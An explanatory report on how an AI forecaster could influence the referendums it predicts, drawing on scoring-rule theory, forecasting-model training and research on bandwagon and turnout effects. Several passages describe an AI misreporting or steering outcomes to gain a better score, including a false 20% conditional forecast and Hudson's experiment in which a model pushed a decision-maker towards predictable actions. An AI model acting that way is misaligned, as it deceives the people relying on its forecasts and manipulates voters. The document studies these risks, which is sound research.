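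The size of the distortion is more reassuring. For squared error and two outcomes, they show that the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting chance has a limit:

gap ≤ strength of influence × distance of the forecast from 50%

The strength of influence is the most that the chance can change per point of change in the forecast. In the drift table, a weight of 0.2 gives a best forecast of 63.3%, which is 13.3 points from 50%. The gap can therefore be at most 0.2 × 13.3, or about 2.7 points, and it equals that limit. So squared error is fairly safe if the AI has little influence.

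Oesterheld and colleagues show how to design a scoring rule for two outcomes that makes the gap as small as desired, provided that an upper limit on the forecast's influence is known. But such a rule penalizes mistakes at some probabilities exponentially more than at others. They warn that an AI trained with it may become much worse at predicting probabilities near one-half than near two-thirds. This would be a problem for the closest referendums, where the probabilities are near one-half.

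With three or more outcomes, such as three street designs on the ballot, no proper scoring rule can make the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities arbitrarily small. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 cases with five outcomes, using a quadratic score equivalent to squared error. The gap averaged 0.10, combining the errors on all five outcomes. Because the simulation used random mathematical responses instead of models of real voters, it shows that sizeable errors are possible but not how large they would be in an election.

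Chan suggests paying forecasters a fixed amount and penalising them if an audit finds that they misreported. This may suit a human expert with a salary, but Chan notes that it is unclear how to penalise an algorithm. An auditor also needs an independent estimate of the true probability.

It may be easier to change what the AI is rewarded for. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several training methods lead to self-consistent or nearly self-consistent forecasts because they treat the outcome as fixed while adjusting the forecast. Suppose the AI forecasts 60% and closure wins. Training then raises its forecasts for similar towns, because a higher number would have been closer to this result. It does not reward the AI for the chance that a higher number would also have made closure more likely to win. If several forecasts are self-consistent, which one the AI reaches depends on arbitrary details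 such as where training started.

### Forecasts that depend on the response

An AI can give a separate probability for each way that people might respond to its forecast, instead of a single probability. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with Covid-19. If a forecast of many infections makes the government impose social distancing, which prevents them, and a forecast of few infections makes it do nothing, neither forecast can be correct. But a forecaster can correctly say that there will be many infections without distancing and few with it.

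This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response. Once we know whether the government imposed distancing, learning the forecast must not change our prediction of infections. A hidden factor that affects both the response and the outcome can break this condition, so it helps to check for one. When the condition holds, the probabilities don't depend on the forecast, and exactly one set of them is correct. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which variables can affect which, no weaker condition guarantees that a correct forecast exists.

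The condition could hold for a forecast that the town's AI keeps to itself. The AI could estimate the chance that closure wins the vote if the AI closes the street during the campaign, and the chance if it leaves the street open. If these estimates affect voters only through the AI's decision to close the street or leave it open, they don't change the chances they describe. But if the AI posts them on the town's website, residents may react to the estimates themselves. The AI would then need a separate forecast for every possible pattern of reactions, and residents would learn little from the list.

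Even when the condition holds, ordinary scoring rules can reward lies. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, explains this with an example from the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. In the town's case, suppose the council will put either full closure or weekend closure on the ballot, and wants whichever is more likely to pass. The AI believes that full closure has a 50% chance and weekend closure 25%. If it reports both honestly, the council chooses full closure, and the AI's expected squared error is 0.25. If it falsely gives full closure a 20% chance, the council chooses weekend closure, and the expected error falls to 0.19. Nobody discovers the lie, because full closure never goes to a vote.

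Boeken and colleagues offer two solutions, but both fit a referendum badly. The first ties the forecaster's score to how good the outcome is for the decision-maker. Residents disagree about which outcome is good, so this would give the AI a stake in one side's victory. The second directly estimates how far the forecast was from the outcome's probability once the forecast was published. A single yes-or-no result isn't enough to estimate that probability, because a side can win whether its chance was 51% or 99%.

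Hudson proposes having two or more forecasters compete, with each scored on how much better it does than the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by making the outcome more predictable, because that helps its rivals equally. If one AI falsely gives full closure a 20% chance, an honest rival can report 50%. A council that acts on the more favourable forecast will put full closure on the ballot, and the honest rival will expect the better score. Hudson proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only such zero-sum competition can produce both honest conditional forecasts and the best decision. The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities.

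### Does training teach an AI to steer?

None of this implies that a real AI would publish the best-scoring forecast. Training can teach an AI to steer votes only if developers reward it based on outcomes it can influence and it has some way to learn how its forecasts affect them.

Hudson shows that steering can arise when both conditions hold. In a small artificial world with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes, a model predicted what would follow from each action, and a simulated decision-maker used those predictions to choose one. Hudson let the training process trace how each prediction changed the choice. The model became more accurate about the actions the decision-maker chose, but much less accurate about the actions overall. Its predictions pushed the decision-maker towards predictable actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Because Hudson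 deliberately built the influence into the training signal, the experiment shows what happens when the incentive is present but doesn't measure how often it would be present.

Most published training methods for language-model forecasters do not directly reward a model for changing a vote, because they use questions whose answers are already settled and can't be affected by a forecast. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training a model with 8 billion parameters on about 50,000 samples, plus 2,000 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. *AlphaBet* (2026) also describes rewarding forecasting agents for low squared error on resolved questions. It identifies two ways for an agent to improve: finding relevant information and turning that information into accurate probabilities. An agent whose forecasts appear before a vote could also improve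 its score by changing the vote.

Other developers train on events that have not happened yet. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes both approaches. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a live training system. Each evening, the system gives a model 500 questions about events due to be settled the next day, such as the highest temperature in Dallas. The model searches the web and gives a probability. The next evening, the system looks up the results, calculates the squared errors and updates the model. Three small open models generally became more accurate and better calibrated over eight days of this training.

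FutureWorld has live feedback, but that isn't enough for an AI to steer outcomes. Han and colleagues describe storing the forecasts until the results arrive, not publishing them, and a forecast that voters never see can't change an election. Steering would become possible if a company trained its AI this way on forecasts that millions of voters could read. Han and colleagues did not test for steering.

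The incentive to steer would still depend on how the model is trained. FutureWorld has the model make four attempts at each question and learn from how each scored compared with the other three. If the company published one of the four forecasts and it influenced a vote, all four would be scored against the same result. Making that result more predictable would help the other attempts too, much as in Hudson's competition. This should weaken the incentive to steer, at least when the influence is modest. A method that compared scores from different votes would not weaken it in this way.

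Hudson also describes ways for steering to arise without such training. A company might test several models on live questions, publish their forecasts and keep the model with the best record. If one model happened to improve its score by influencing votes, the company would select it without knowing why it did well. An AI might also plan ahead by comparing the scores it expects from different forecasts. Even an AI trained only on past questions might learn to pursue accuracy in general, and start to steer once it can influence events. Hudson suggests this last possibility but does not demonstrate it. It is also the hardest to rule out by inspecting the training data. A language model's training data includes descriptions of bandwagon effects, so the model could learn that forecasts move votes even if its own forecasts have never moved any.

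Confident forecasts alone would not be good evidence of steering, because training can produce them even when every question is about the past. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that models trained on outcomes can drift towards forecasts near 0% or 100% after enough training, and treats this as a sign that the model is no longer searching and reasoning properly.

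A more informative test would be to ask the AI the same question twice, saying once that its forecast will be public and once that it will stay private. The AI is steering the vote if it announces 100% while privately expecting that announcement to produce an 80% chance. Different answers alone would not prove steering, since an honest AI also allows for the effect of publication.

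## Do forecasts change how people vote?

An AI can steer a vote only if voters respond to its forecasts. The town's bandwagon effect of 0.3 points per point was invented, but researchers have tried to measure the real one, mostly with opinion polls and recently with betting odds. In experiments, people tend to move towards the side shown to be ahead. The shift is usually small and comes mainly from people with no firm view. In real elections, some studies find that published figures help the leader, while others find that they help whoever is behind.

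### Reasons to switch sides

Suppose a resident slightly opposes closing the main street, then reads a forecast of 60% for closure. She might switch to fit in with her neighbours. If conformity is the reason, the effect should be strongest in people with a great need to belong and grow with the size of the majority. It should also be stronger when others can see how people vote, as in a committee that decides by a show of hands.

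She might instead take her neighbours' support as evidence that closure is a good idea. If so, the forecast should have a large effect on people who know little about the plan and almost none on those who have studied it. The effect should also weaken if she learns that many of her neighbours were following the forecast, because she can then learn little about the street from their support.

Some people like to back a winner, or find it easier to like an outcome that looks unavoidable. They care who will win but not by how much, so a forecast of 51% should influence them nearly as much as one of 60%. The 120 joiners who made both 40% and 60% correct forecasts for the town were voters of this kind.

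Sympathy for the losing side works in the opposite direction. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, distinguish two ideas of fairness. People who care about equality may help a trailing party, while people who think rewards should follow performance may feel that the leading party has earned their vote. Sympathy probably matters more for parties and candidates than for street plans, though residents might feel sorry for shopkeepers who are losing the argument.

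Strategic voting depends on how many options there are. In a referendum with two options, a voter who cares only about which one wins gains nothing by voting for the one she likes less. With three street designs on the ballot, voters who prefer the one in third place may switch to the one in second, so strategic voting doesn't always help the leader. Lammers and colleagues add that some voters support smaller parties to stop one party from gaining too much power. Even in the town's referendum, a resident who favours closure but wants the council to proceed cautiously might similarly vote against it once she is sure it will pass.

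### How far do people move?

An experiment in the 2011 Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large American survey, resembles the town's situation because it concerned policies instead of candidates. The polling company YouGov asked 234 people online how likely they would be to vote for each of three policies in a national referendum: withdrawing a meaningful number of troops from Afghanistan, signing more free trade agreements, and paying for election campaigns with public money.

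After some unrelated questions, respondents saw a figure for the percentage of Americans who supported each policy. The survey described it as an average of the best available polls, but a computer had picked it at random between 20% and 80%. Respondents then said again how likely they would be to vote for the policy. Because the figures were random, they could not reflect respondents' existing views. The experiment also shows what a fabricated poll might do.

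People who saw a figure of 80% were about 8 percentage points more likely to support a policy than people who saw 20%. There were few respondents, so the data are compatible with a difference of anywhere from about 4 to 13 points. If the effect is spread evenly, each extra point in the published figure adds about 0.14 points of support, a little under half of the town's 0.3.

With an effect of 0.14, the AI's self-consistent forecast would be 52.3%, while closure would get 52% without a forecast. Publishing the forecast would add about two votes for closure out of 600. Steering the vote would also be harder to hide. If closure were heading for 48%, the AI would have to forecast about 65% to raise it to 50%, and the forecast would miss the result by 15 points.

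These averages hide large differences between people. Raising the figure from 20% to 80% moved someone who had started out exactly undecided by about 19 points, or about 0.3 points for each point added to the figure. According to the same estimates, it hardly moved someone who had been certain either way. A forecast would therefore have much more influence on a question that few residents had thought about than on one that had divided the town for years.

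The effect also seemed to differ by policy. It was 13.5 points for free trade, 6.3 for Afghanistan and 3.5 for campaign funding, and only the free trade effect was statistically distinguishable from zero. One explanation is that free trade did not divide Americans neatly by party in 2011, and more respondents were undecided about it. This is plausible, but the experiment was too small to establish it, since the 10-point gap between free trade and campaign funding has a margin of error of roughly 12 points.

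Respondents in the experiment saw a single figure once and answered straight away. In a real campaign, the effect might fade or build up, and rival polls might contradict each other. Respondents also gave up nothing by answering the survey. In a 2021 experiment by Farjam, which Lammers and colleagues cite as strong evidence of a bandwagon effect, participants were more likely to donate to a charity if a majority of the other participants supported it. This suggests that people will follow a majority when they are giving something away, but donors, unlike voters, have no losing side to rescue and no reason to choose strategically.

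### Why real elections are harder to interpret

In a real campaign, it's hard to tell whether a poll changed votes, because the same events can affect both. Suppose a newspaper reveals that closing the main street will cost twice as much as the council said. Support drops in the next poll, and closure then loses the referendum. The news could have caused both the drop and the loss, without the poll influencing anyone. Even without any news, a poll may pick up a shift in opinion that had already begun and would have continued without the poll. It's also hard to find a comparison group, because almost everyone in the town can see the same forecast.

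Asking voters what they expect doesn't solve the problem, because people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them. In a follow-up survey to the policy experiment, each extra point of popularity that respondents thought a policy had went with 0.74 to 1 point more support for it, depending on the policy. In the experiment itself, where the popularity figure was set at random, an extra point added only 0.14. Treating the survey correlation as the effect of a forecast would overstate that effect at least fivefold.

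Researchers can get better evidence when an accident or a rule gives some voters information that others lack. Lammers and colleagues describe two such cases, with opposite results. In Brazil's 2018 presidential election, technical faults delayed some people's votes until after officials had begun announcing results. Araújo and Gatto compared these votes with earlier ones and found a sizeable bandwagon effect and no underdog effect. In India, a ban on publishing polls took effect at different times in different states. Chatterjee and Kamal found that trailing parties did better where voters could still see polls.

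Neither case establishes what a forecast would do elsewhere. Brazil's late voters saw actual results, which are more credible than a prediction, and the places with faulty equipment may have differed from the rest in other ways. In India, the comparison is valid only if nothing else changed in a state when the ban took effect. Both findings could also be right, since voters may shift toward the leader in one election and toward the trailing parties in another.

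Bandwagon and underdog effects can also occur in the same election and cancel out. Suppose the AI forecasts a win for closure, and 30 of the town's 600 voters switch to supporting it while 28 switch to opposing it. Support for closure rises by only two votes, although the forecast changed 58. Lammers and colleagues think this helps explain why research based on vote totals has found mixed results.

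Only the net change affects the result of a referendum, but a net change of almost zero in one referendum doesn't mean the next forecast will be harmless. If the next vote arouses no sympathy for the losing side, the 28 who moved against the forecast may not move this time, and the 30 who moved with it would then be enough to decide a close vote.

### Who follows the leader, and who helps the loser?

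Researchers have to follow individual voters to see both kinds of switching. Lammers and colleagues did this with about 1,000 Polish adults around the 2019 parliamentary election. Two parties led the polls with about 40% and 25%, and three others had between 7% and 15%. A month before the election, participants said how they planned to vote, took a 16-question quiz on Polish politics and answered questions about their motives. Afterwards they reported how they had voted. A switch from a smaller party to one of the two leaders counted as a bandwagon shift, and the reverse counted as an underdog shift.

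People who did badly on the quiz were more likely to move to the leading parties, while people who cared about equality were more likely to move to the trailing ones. A need to belong did not explain the bandwagon shifts, and Lammers and colleagues conclude that people were relying on a rule of thumb that the majority is usually right, rather than trying to share in a victory.

The Polish data alone can't show that polls caused any of this, because everyone had access to the same polls. People who know little about politics may just change their minds more often, and someone who leaves a small party at random is likely to end up with a large one. Lammers and colleagues therefore ran two further experiments with simulated elections, one in the United States and one in the European Union, varying participants' expertise and concern for fairness. Low expertise increased the bandwagon effect,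 and concern for fairness increased the underdog effect. These experiments support the explanation, although the result of a simulated election doesn't affect participants' lives.

The study provides weaker evidence about strategic voting. Answers to its questions about not wanting to waste a vote were fairly inconsistent, even after the researchers dropped one question, so this measure may not have detected a real motive. Poland also elects its parliament by proportional representation, so a party with 15% of the vote wins a good number of seats. Voters therefore have less reason to desert it than they would in a contest with a single winner.

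If the rule of thumb is the main reason for bandwagon effects, a town could weaken them by telling residents more about the plan. A resident who knows how much traffic the side streets will carry needs to rely less on what her neighbours think. Hiding the forecast would also weaken the effect, but it wouldn't tell residents any more about the plan.

### Do betting odds change votes or only expectations?

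Most people now see win probabilities through prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, where users trade contracts that pay out if, for example, a particular candidate wins. The price serves as an estimate of the candidate's chance. On 20 October 2026, two weeks before the US midterm elections, the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, published the results of an experiment it had supported. According to *New Study Finds Prediction Markets Are Influencing Voters* (Lee, 2026), the main finding is that market odds shift voters' views of which candidates are electable.

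According to *Studie*, a Swedish news report from Dagens PS, nearly 2,000 Americans who described themselves as registered voters judged invented candidates for Congress, some of whom came with odds from Kalshi. Respondents picked a candidate with a 67% chance as the likely winner 10 percentage points more often than one with a 50% chance. At 84%, the difference was 20 points.

Only 19% of respondents thought that prediction markets were accurate, compared with 37% for ordinary polls, and warning them about the markets did not change how much they relied on the odds. This suggests that a forecast, including one from an AI, can change expectations even among people who say they don't trust the source, and that a disclaimer may not help. But the candidates were invented, so respondents had little other information. Voters in a real race usually know the candidates' parties and often recognise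 their names.

These figures measure who people think will win, not whom they would vote for. Dagens PS does not report any change in votes. It infers that the odds could eventually affect votes because many people vote for the candidate they expect to win. That inference needs its own evidence, and the Indian study shows that it can be wrong. Voters may support a party because they learn that it is behind.

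Even if all the voters who change sides move to the favourite, a forecast is likely to change votes much less than it changes expectations. Suppose a forecast leads an extra 120 of the town's 600 voters, or 20 points, to expect closure to win, and one in ten of them switches to voting for it. Closure gains 12 votes, or 2 points, which is enough to decide a close referendum. The one in ten is an invented figure, and the experiment would need to measure the real one.

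Expectations may affect votes more in a primary, where a party's supporters choose its candidate. Voters who mainly want their party to win the general election have a good reason to consider who is electable. Party labels also don't help them choose, since all the candidates belong to the same party.

Win probabilities can mislead people in a way that vote shares don't. In July 2026, Tufts University's news site compared two forecasts of the Senate race in Maine (Tufts Now, 2026). A poll put the Democrat, Troy Jackson, at 49% and the Republican, Susan Collins, at 46%, while bettors on Polymarket gave the Democrats a 68% chance of winning. The two figures are compatible, but someone who mistakes 68% for a share of the vote will expect a landslide. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, 2021) found in a survey experiment that win probabilities confused some potential voters and made an election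 seem less competitive. They also reduced voting in a simulated election, which is an effect on turnout rather than on the choice between candidates.

The same confusion could enlarge a bandwagon effect. If the effect were as large as in the policy experiment, forecasting a 52.5% vote share for closure would add about two votes for closure. If the AI instead published the equivalent 80% chance that closure wins, and every resident misread it as a vote share, the forecast would add about 24 votes. Not everyone would misread it, and the AI could make the mistake less likely by publishing the expected share next to the win probability.

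*Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that when high odds make an outcome seem inevitable, people stop asking which outcome they prefer and start asking how to position themselves for it. Some will then back the favourite, and others will abandon a candidate who seems to have no chance. The paper does not measure this effect, and its argument assumes that voters see the odds. Brian Schaffner, a political scientist at Tufts, doubts that prediction markets sway elections, because few people follow them.

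### Strategic advice in Los Angeles

A forecast can influence voters who don't follow the odds, because advice on how to vote strategically relies on a forecast. One example comes from the Los Angeles mayoral primary of June 2026, in which the top two candidates would advance to the general election. *Who should I vote for?* (2026), The Philadelphia Inquirer's republication of a New York Times report, describes how a voter named Mia Taylor photographed her ballot and asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, whom to vote for.

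Claude declined at first. Taylor, who calls herself a liberal Democrat, then asked it for links to respected progressive groups and for help with strategic voting. In the mayor's race, she wanted to stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican who for a time looked likely to take one of the top two places. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a city council member. Another voter in the same report, Robert Siebelink, narrowed the 61 candidates for governor of California to two Democrats, asked Claude how to vote strategically, and settled on Xavier Becerra.

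Prediction markets also favoured Pratt to advance, according to *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation*, an AFP story in The Straits Times. Bass and Raman advanced instead. Right-wing influencers then cited the odds as evidence of fraud, although a favourite can lose a fair election.

Nothing here shows that Claude's advice or the odds affected the result. The New York Times report doesn't say how Taylor voted or whether Claude used betting odds, and one vote would not have decided the race. Pratt's loss has several possible explanations. The odds might have alarmed his opponents into voting strategically, making the forecast self-defeating. Traders might also have misjudged the race, or they might have judged it correctly and the less likely outcome happened.

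Voting for Bass, as advised, was not obviously the best way to keep Pratt out of the top two, because both Bass and Raman had to finish ahead of him. A vote for Bass would help if she was at risk of coming third, but if she was safely ahead, a vote for Raman would be more useful. Voters therefore needed a forecast of the order in which all three would finish, not just the knowledge that Pratt was likely to advance.

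This kind of mistake would hardly matter if one voter made it, but it could change the result if a chatbot gave many people the same advice. Suppose Bass was heading for 34% of the vote, Raman for 29% and Pratt for 28%. If 2% of all voters had followed the advice and switched from Raman to Bass to try to stop Pratt, Raman would have dropped to 27% and Pratt would have advanced instead.

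## Do forecasts change who turns out to vote?

A forecast can change a result without changing anyone's opinion, by convincing some people not to bother voting. Turnout was much lower in French territories where voters could already know who had won. Forecasts that leave the result in doubt seem to have smaller effects, and findings differ on which side's supporters stay home.

### Why vote if the result looks certain?

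A *pivotal* voter is one whose single vote decides the result. Anthony Downs in 1957, and William Riker and Peter Ordeshook in 1968, pointed out that a strictly self-interested person would not vote in a large election, because one vote almost never decides it. Westwood, writing with Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes, gives the standard formula. A person should vote if

P × B + D > C

P is a voter's estimate of the chance that her vote decides the result. B is what she gains if her side wins, D is the satisfaction of doing a civic duty, and C is the burden of voting, such as the time it takes.

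Suppose a resident would give up 20 hours to have the main street closed, and voting takes her 15 minutes. If 600 other people vote, her vote decides the referendum only if they split 300 to 300. She trusts the AI's forecast of the vote share and knows that its errors have a standard deviation of three points. If the AI forecasts 50% for closure, the chance of an exact split is about 2.2%. Voting is then worth 2.2% of 20 hours to her, or about 27 minutes, so she votes. If the AI forecasts 55%, the chance drops to about 0.6% and voting is worth only about 7 minutes, so she stays home unless fulfilling her sense of duty is worth at least another 8 minutes to her.

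A forecast vote share of 52.5%, which means about an 80% chance of winning, still leaves a 1.6% chance of an exact tie, so voting is worth 19 minutes of the voter's time. If she hears "80%" and concludes that her vote no longer matters, she is overreacting.

In a national election, a tie is so unlikely that only a sense of duty could lead a person who follows the formula to vote. Riker and Ordeshook suggested that people may still feel their vote could matter when a race is close. If so, a forecast would affect turnout by changing that feeling, and few voters would do any arithmetic.

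The formula doesn't show which side a confident forecast would hurt, because a vote against closure can break a tie just as well as a vote for it. Supporters might become complacent while opponents rally. But some people like to take part in a victory, and they may be more likely to vote when their side is ahead. *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) calls this a bandwagon effect on turnout, distinct from one that makes people switch sides. Opponents may also lose heart. *Midterm elections shaping up as big business for gamblers* (Levy, 2026) reports analysts' concern that voters who see long odds against their candidate on prediction markets will stay at home.

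### How staying at home can reverse a result

Suppose 520 of the town's 1,000 eligible voters favour closure and 480 oppose it. Without a forecast, 60% of each group would vote, and closure would win by 312 votes to 288. The AI then announces that closure is almost certain to win. The table shows how the result depends on who stays at home.

| | Turnout of supporters | Turnout of opponents | Votes for and against | Share for closure |
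|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 60% | 60% | 312 to 288 | 52.0% |
| Supporters relax | 54% | 60% | 281 to 288 | 49.4% |
| Both sides lose interest | 54% | 54% | 281 to 259 | 52.0% |
| Opponents give up | 60% | 54% | 312 to 259 | 54.6% |

If opponents keep voting at 60%, closure loses once turnout among its supporters falls below about 55.4%, which takes just 25 more supporters staying home. The forecast would then have made itself wrong, even though most residents still wanted the street closed.

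A voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, twice as much as one who stays home. Thirteen switches would have been enough to defeat closure. But persuading someone to skip a vote may be easier than persuading them to change their mind.

### Win probabilities and vote shares

Westwood surveyed 4,151 Americans to test how people interpret the two kinds of forecast. Respondents read about an invented Senate race between a candidate who shared most of their views and one who didn't. One group saw the first candidate's expected share of the vote, which varied from 45% to 55%. Another group saw the equivalent chance of winning, which varied from 13% to 87%, and a third group saw both.

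People who read that their candidate would get 55% of the vote expected 56.5% on average. Those who read that their candidate had the equivalent 87% chance of winning expected 64.6% of the vote, which would be a landslide. Across all the forecasts, people who saw a win probability were about 7 points more certain who would win, on a 100-point scale.

Few people simply mistook the win probability for the vote share. Among those who saw only the win probability, 8.6% gave an expected vote share within a point of it. Among those who saw both figures, 2.1% did so, which supports publishing them side by side.

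But vote shares misled people too. Those who saw the 55% share put the candidate's chance of winning at about 60%, when it was 87%. Those who saw the 87% figure also guessed too low, at about 70%, but came closer. If the town's AI published only vote shares to keep turnout up, it would rely partly on residents not realising how likely closure was to win.

Around 93% of respondents said they would vote, whichever forecast they saw. Since people can say this in a survey without having to vote, Westwood also ran a game with money at stake. The 1,171 players each started with $15 and played five rounds on a team. Voting for the team cost $1. Players won $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a forecast vote share and a win probability. They thought these came from a poll of the players, but a computer had picked them at random.

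Compared with even odds, a 70% chance of winning lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points and a 90% chance lowered it by 6.9. Changes in the vote share had no detectable effect.

Forecasts of vote share may also discourage voting. For each point further from 50%, voting fell by an estimated 0.17 points for win probabilities and 0.13 points for vote shares. The estimate for vote shares was much less precise, partly because they ranged only from 40% to 60%. Players also saw both figures at once, so anyone who relied on the win probability had little reason to look at the vote share. In competitive elections, though, vote shares stay close to 50% while win probabilities can pass 90%, so in practice win probabilities probably discourage more people from voting.

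The players did not follow the pivotal-voter formula. Winning instead of losing was worth $4, so paying $1 to vote made financial sense only for someone with more than a 25% chance of deciding the result. In a follow-up, Westwood varied the group size that players were told, from about 32 to 512 members. Group size made no detectable difference, although one vote matters much more in a small group. Players seem to have had only a rough sense of whether their vote might count. A forecast of 80% could therefore discourage people from voting even when their chance of breaking a tie had hardly changed.

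If a 90% forecast had the same effect on supporters of closure and none on opponents, closure would get 276 votes and lose. But Westwood found no evidence that players reacted differently when the forecast favoured their team. If both sides in the town reacted alike, closure would still win with 52% of the vote.

Westwood suggests that this kind of complacency may have contributed to Hillary Clinton's defeat in the 2016 US presidential election. Forecasters put her chance of winning at 70% to 99%, and she lost Michigan by 0.2 points, Pennsylvania by 0.7 and Wisconsin by 0.8. Democrats were more likely than other voters to expect a comfortable win. In surveys going back to 1952, people who expected one candidate to win easily were about 2.5% less likely to vote. But these surveys can't show that forecasts caused either the confidence or the lower turnout. Paying little attention to politics,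 for example, might lead someone both to misjudge the race and to skip the vote.

### When voters already know the result

The largest effect in a real election comes from voters who could know the result before they voted. Until 2005, all of France voted on a Sunday. At 8 pm in Paris, television channels announced an estimated result, based on exit polls and early counts, that always had the leading candidates in the right order. People in five overseas territories to the west, including Martinique and French Polynesia, could still vote after that because of the time difference. They made up only about 1.5% of the electorate, so in nearly every round their votes could not change the outcome. A reform then moved their vote to Saturday.

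Morton and colleagues compared these territories with French territories to the east of the mainland, where people had always voted before the announcement. Between the presidential elections of 2002 and 2007, average turnout rose from 55% to 64% in the east and from 46% to 65% in the west. They estimate from the extra rise in the west that knowing the result had lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points. Other versions of the analysis gave figures from 6 to 18 points, depending on how they allowed for population sizes and existing trends.

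The comparison involves only nine overseas territories, but parliamentary elections provide a check. Each territory elects its own representatives in them, so news from the mainland doesn't settle the local contest. Morton and colleagues found no significant change in turnout for those elections after the reform, which makes it less likely that an unrelated development in the west explains the rise.

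They also found that presidential results in the western territories followed the mainland's more closely before the reform than after it, which suggests a bandwagon effect. This evidence is weaker because the data cover only four rounds of voting after the reform, so the local popularity of a few candidates could produce the same pattern. The data also cannot distinguish people who switched to the winner from supporters of the winner who became more likely to vote.

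An 11-point drop would take the town's turnout from 60% to 49%. If the drop were equal on both sides, closure would still win, unless the town's rules required at least half of eligible residents to vote. Under such a rule, the forecast could block closure without changing either side's share of the vote.

Six weeks ahead, the AI can offer only a probability, so it can't create this situation. Leaked exit polls are a closer comparison, though they too come on polling day. French media are not allowed to publish exit polls from French elections before voting ends, but Belgian and Swiss media often do. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* estimates that turnout fell by 3 to 4 points after such a release in the second round of that year's presidential election. The estimate comes from comparing turnout across times of day, rounds and earlier elections, so anything else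 unusual about that afternoon could have affected it.

### When the race is still open

The French studies concern results that were known or nearly known. Researchers have also told voters how close an undecided race was, and their findings conflict.

In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) asked Americans how close they expected the 2010 elections for state governor to be. They showed some people a poll in which the race was close and others a poll in which it wasn't. People revised their expectations, though they still overestimated the chance of a very close result. But those who expected a close race were no more likely to vote. A much larger experiment during the 2014 elections also found little relationship between polls and turnout. Gerber and colleagues caution that the strength of this evidence depends on assumptions about how much the polls changed people's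 beliefs.

In *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024) found that messages meant to make a race seem closer raised turnout. They point out that some earlier experiments compared a message about closeness with a different kind of appeal, so the wording could have affected turnout separately from any belief about the race. How a message is delivered may also matter. According to Westwood, earlier work found that telling people about a close poll by telephone raised turnout among those who answered, while postcards had no effect, though there is no way to tell whether the recipients read them.

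Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2023) studied polls that reached a whole population in *Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout*. Most people in the Swiss canton of Geneva vote by post over two or three weeks, and officials record how many ballots arrive each day. The last national poll usually comes out 11 days before a referendum. If the expectation of a close result makes people more likely to vote, turnout should rise just after a close poll, but not before it.

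Across 52 voting days, when a poll was 7.65 points closer than average (one standard deviation), turnout was about 0.4 percentage points higher on each of the three days after its release, or 1.2 points in total. Turnout before the release had been no different. Campaigns placed more newspaper advertisements after close polls, but only from the third day, too late to explain most of the increase. The extra turnout seems to have lasted until the end of voting, rather than coming from people who simply posted their ballots earlier than they otherwise would have, but the evidence for this is less precise.

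Bursztyn and colleagues also compared turnout before and after 1998, when Swiss public television began sponsoring national polls. Before then, people had to guess national opinion largely from those around them. In municipalities that usually resembled the country, turnout was 1.7 points higher when a referendum was closer, compared with only 0.7 points higher in those that didn't. Once polls were available, the increase was about 2.5 points in both. This suggests polls affect turnout by informing people about the race. It also suggests a forecast would add less in a town of 1,000, where residents can learn much about a local vote from their neighbours.

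Differences in exposure to polls could explain much of the conflict with Gerber and colleagues. Americans who received an experimenter's poll and those in the comparison group could all see plenty of other polls before election day, so the two groups might have expected much the same result when they decided whether to vote. Bursztyn and colleagues offer this explanation, and their data fit it, since turnout responded more to close polls in cantons whose newspapers covered them more.

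The effect may also depend on what else is on the ballot. A French presidential election is the only contest on its ballot, so a voter who thinks it is already decided has no other contest to turn out for. An American election for governor usually shares the ballot with other contests, and people may turn out for those. The town's forecast would probably affect turnout more if the street were the only question on the ballot.

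None of these studies tested AI forecasts. The effect on turnout may be too small to notice if the AI posts a figure on a council page that few people visit. If local newspapers repeat the figure every day, the Swiss polls are a better guide. The Geneva estimate implies that a forecast of 52% instead of 60% would bring out about 12 more residents in the town. Even if all 12 voted against closure, closure would still win by 312 votes to 300.

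### Which side stays at home?

In Switzerland, closer polls raised turnout more in municipalities that leaned towards the trailing side. Bursztyn and colleagues inferred each municipality's leaning from its votes for the parties that backed the trailing side. After a poll of average closeness (about 61% to 39%), a municipality with 20 points more support for the trailing side had about 0.25 points higher turnout. After a poll of about 55% to 45%, the difference was about 0.5 points. When the poll was close, the trailing side also did better in the count in those municipalities.

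The paper calls this an underdog effect, but it also means that a poll showing a wide gap hurt the trailing side more than one showing a narrow gap. Opponents of closure would therefore be more likely to stay home if the AI forecast 61% for closure than if it forecast 55%.

Laboratory elections support the same conclusion. In *What Makes Voters Turn Out*, Agranov, Goeree and colleagues (2017) gave participants a choice between voting at a cost and abstaining, and varied the polling information they received about other participants' preferences. The bigger the lead participants expected for their own side, the more likely they were to vote. Polls therefore increased turnout among the expected majority, and the published version (2018) reports more landslides. These results contradict the pivotal-voter account, in which a big expected lead gives people on both sides less reason to vote.

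In the laboratory, members of the leading side voted more as their expected lead grew. In Switzerland, however, total turnout fell when polls were less close, so any extra turnout among the leader's supporters did not make up for the people who stayed home. Both findings still suggest that a confident forecast discourages the trailing side more than the leading side, which would tend to make the forecast come true. For complacency to reverse the result, as it does in the table's referendum, the forecast would have to discourage the leading side more.

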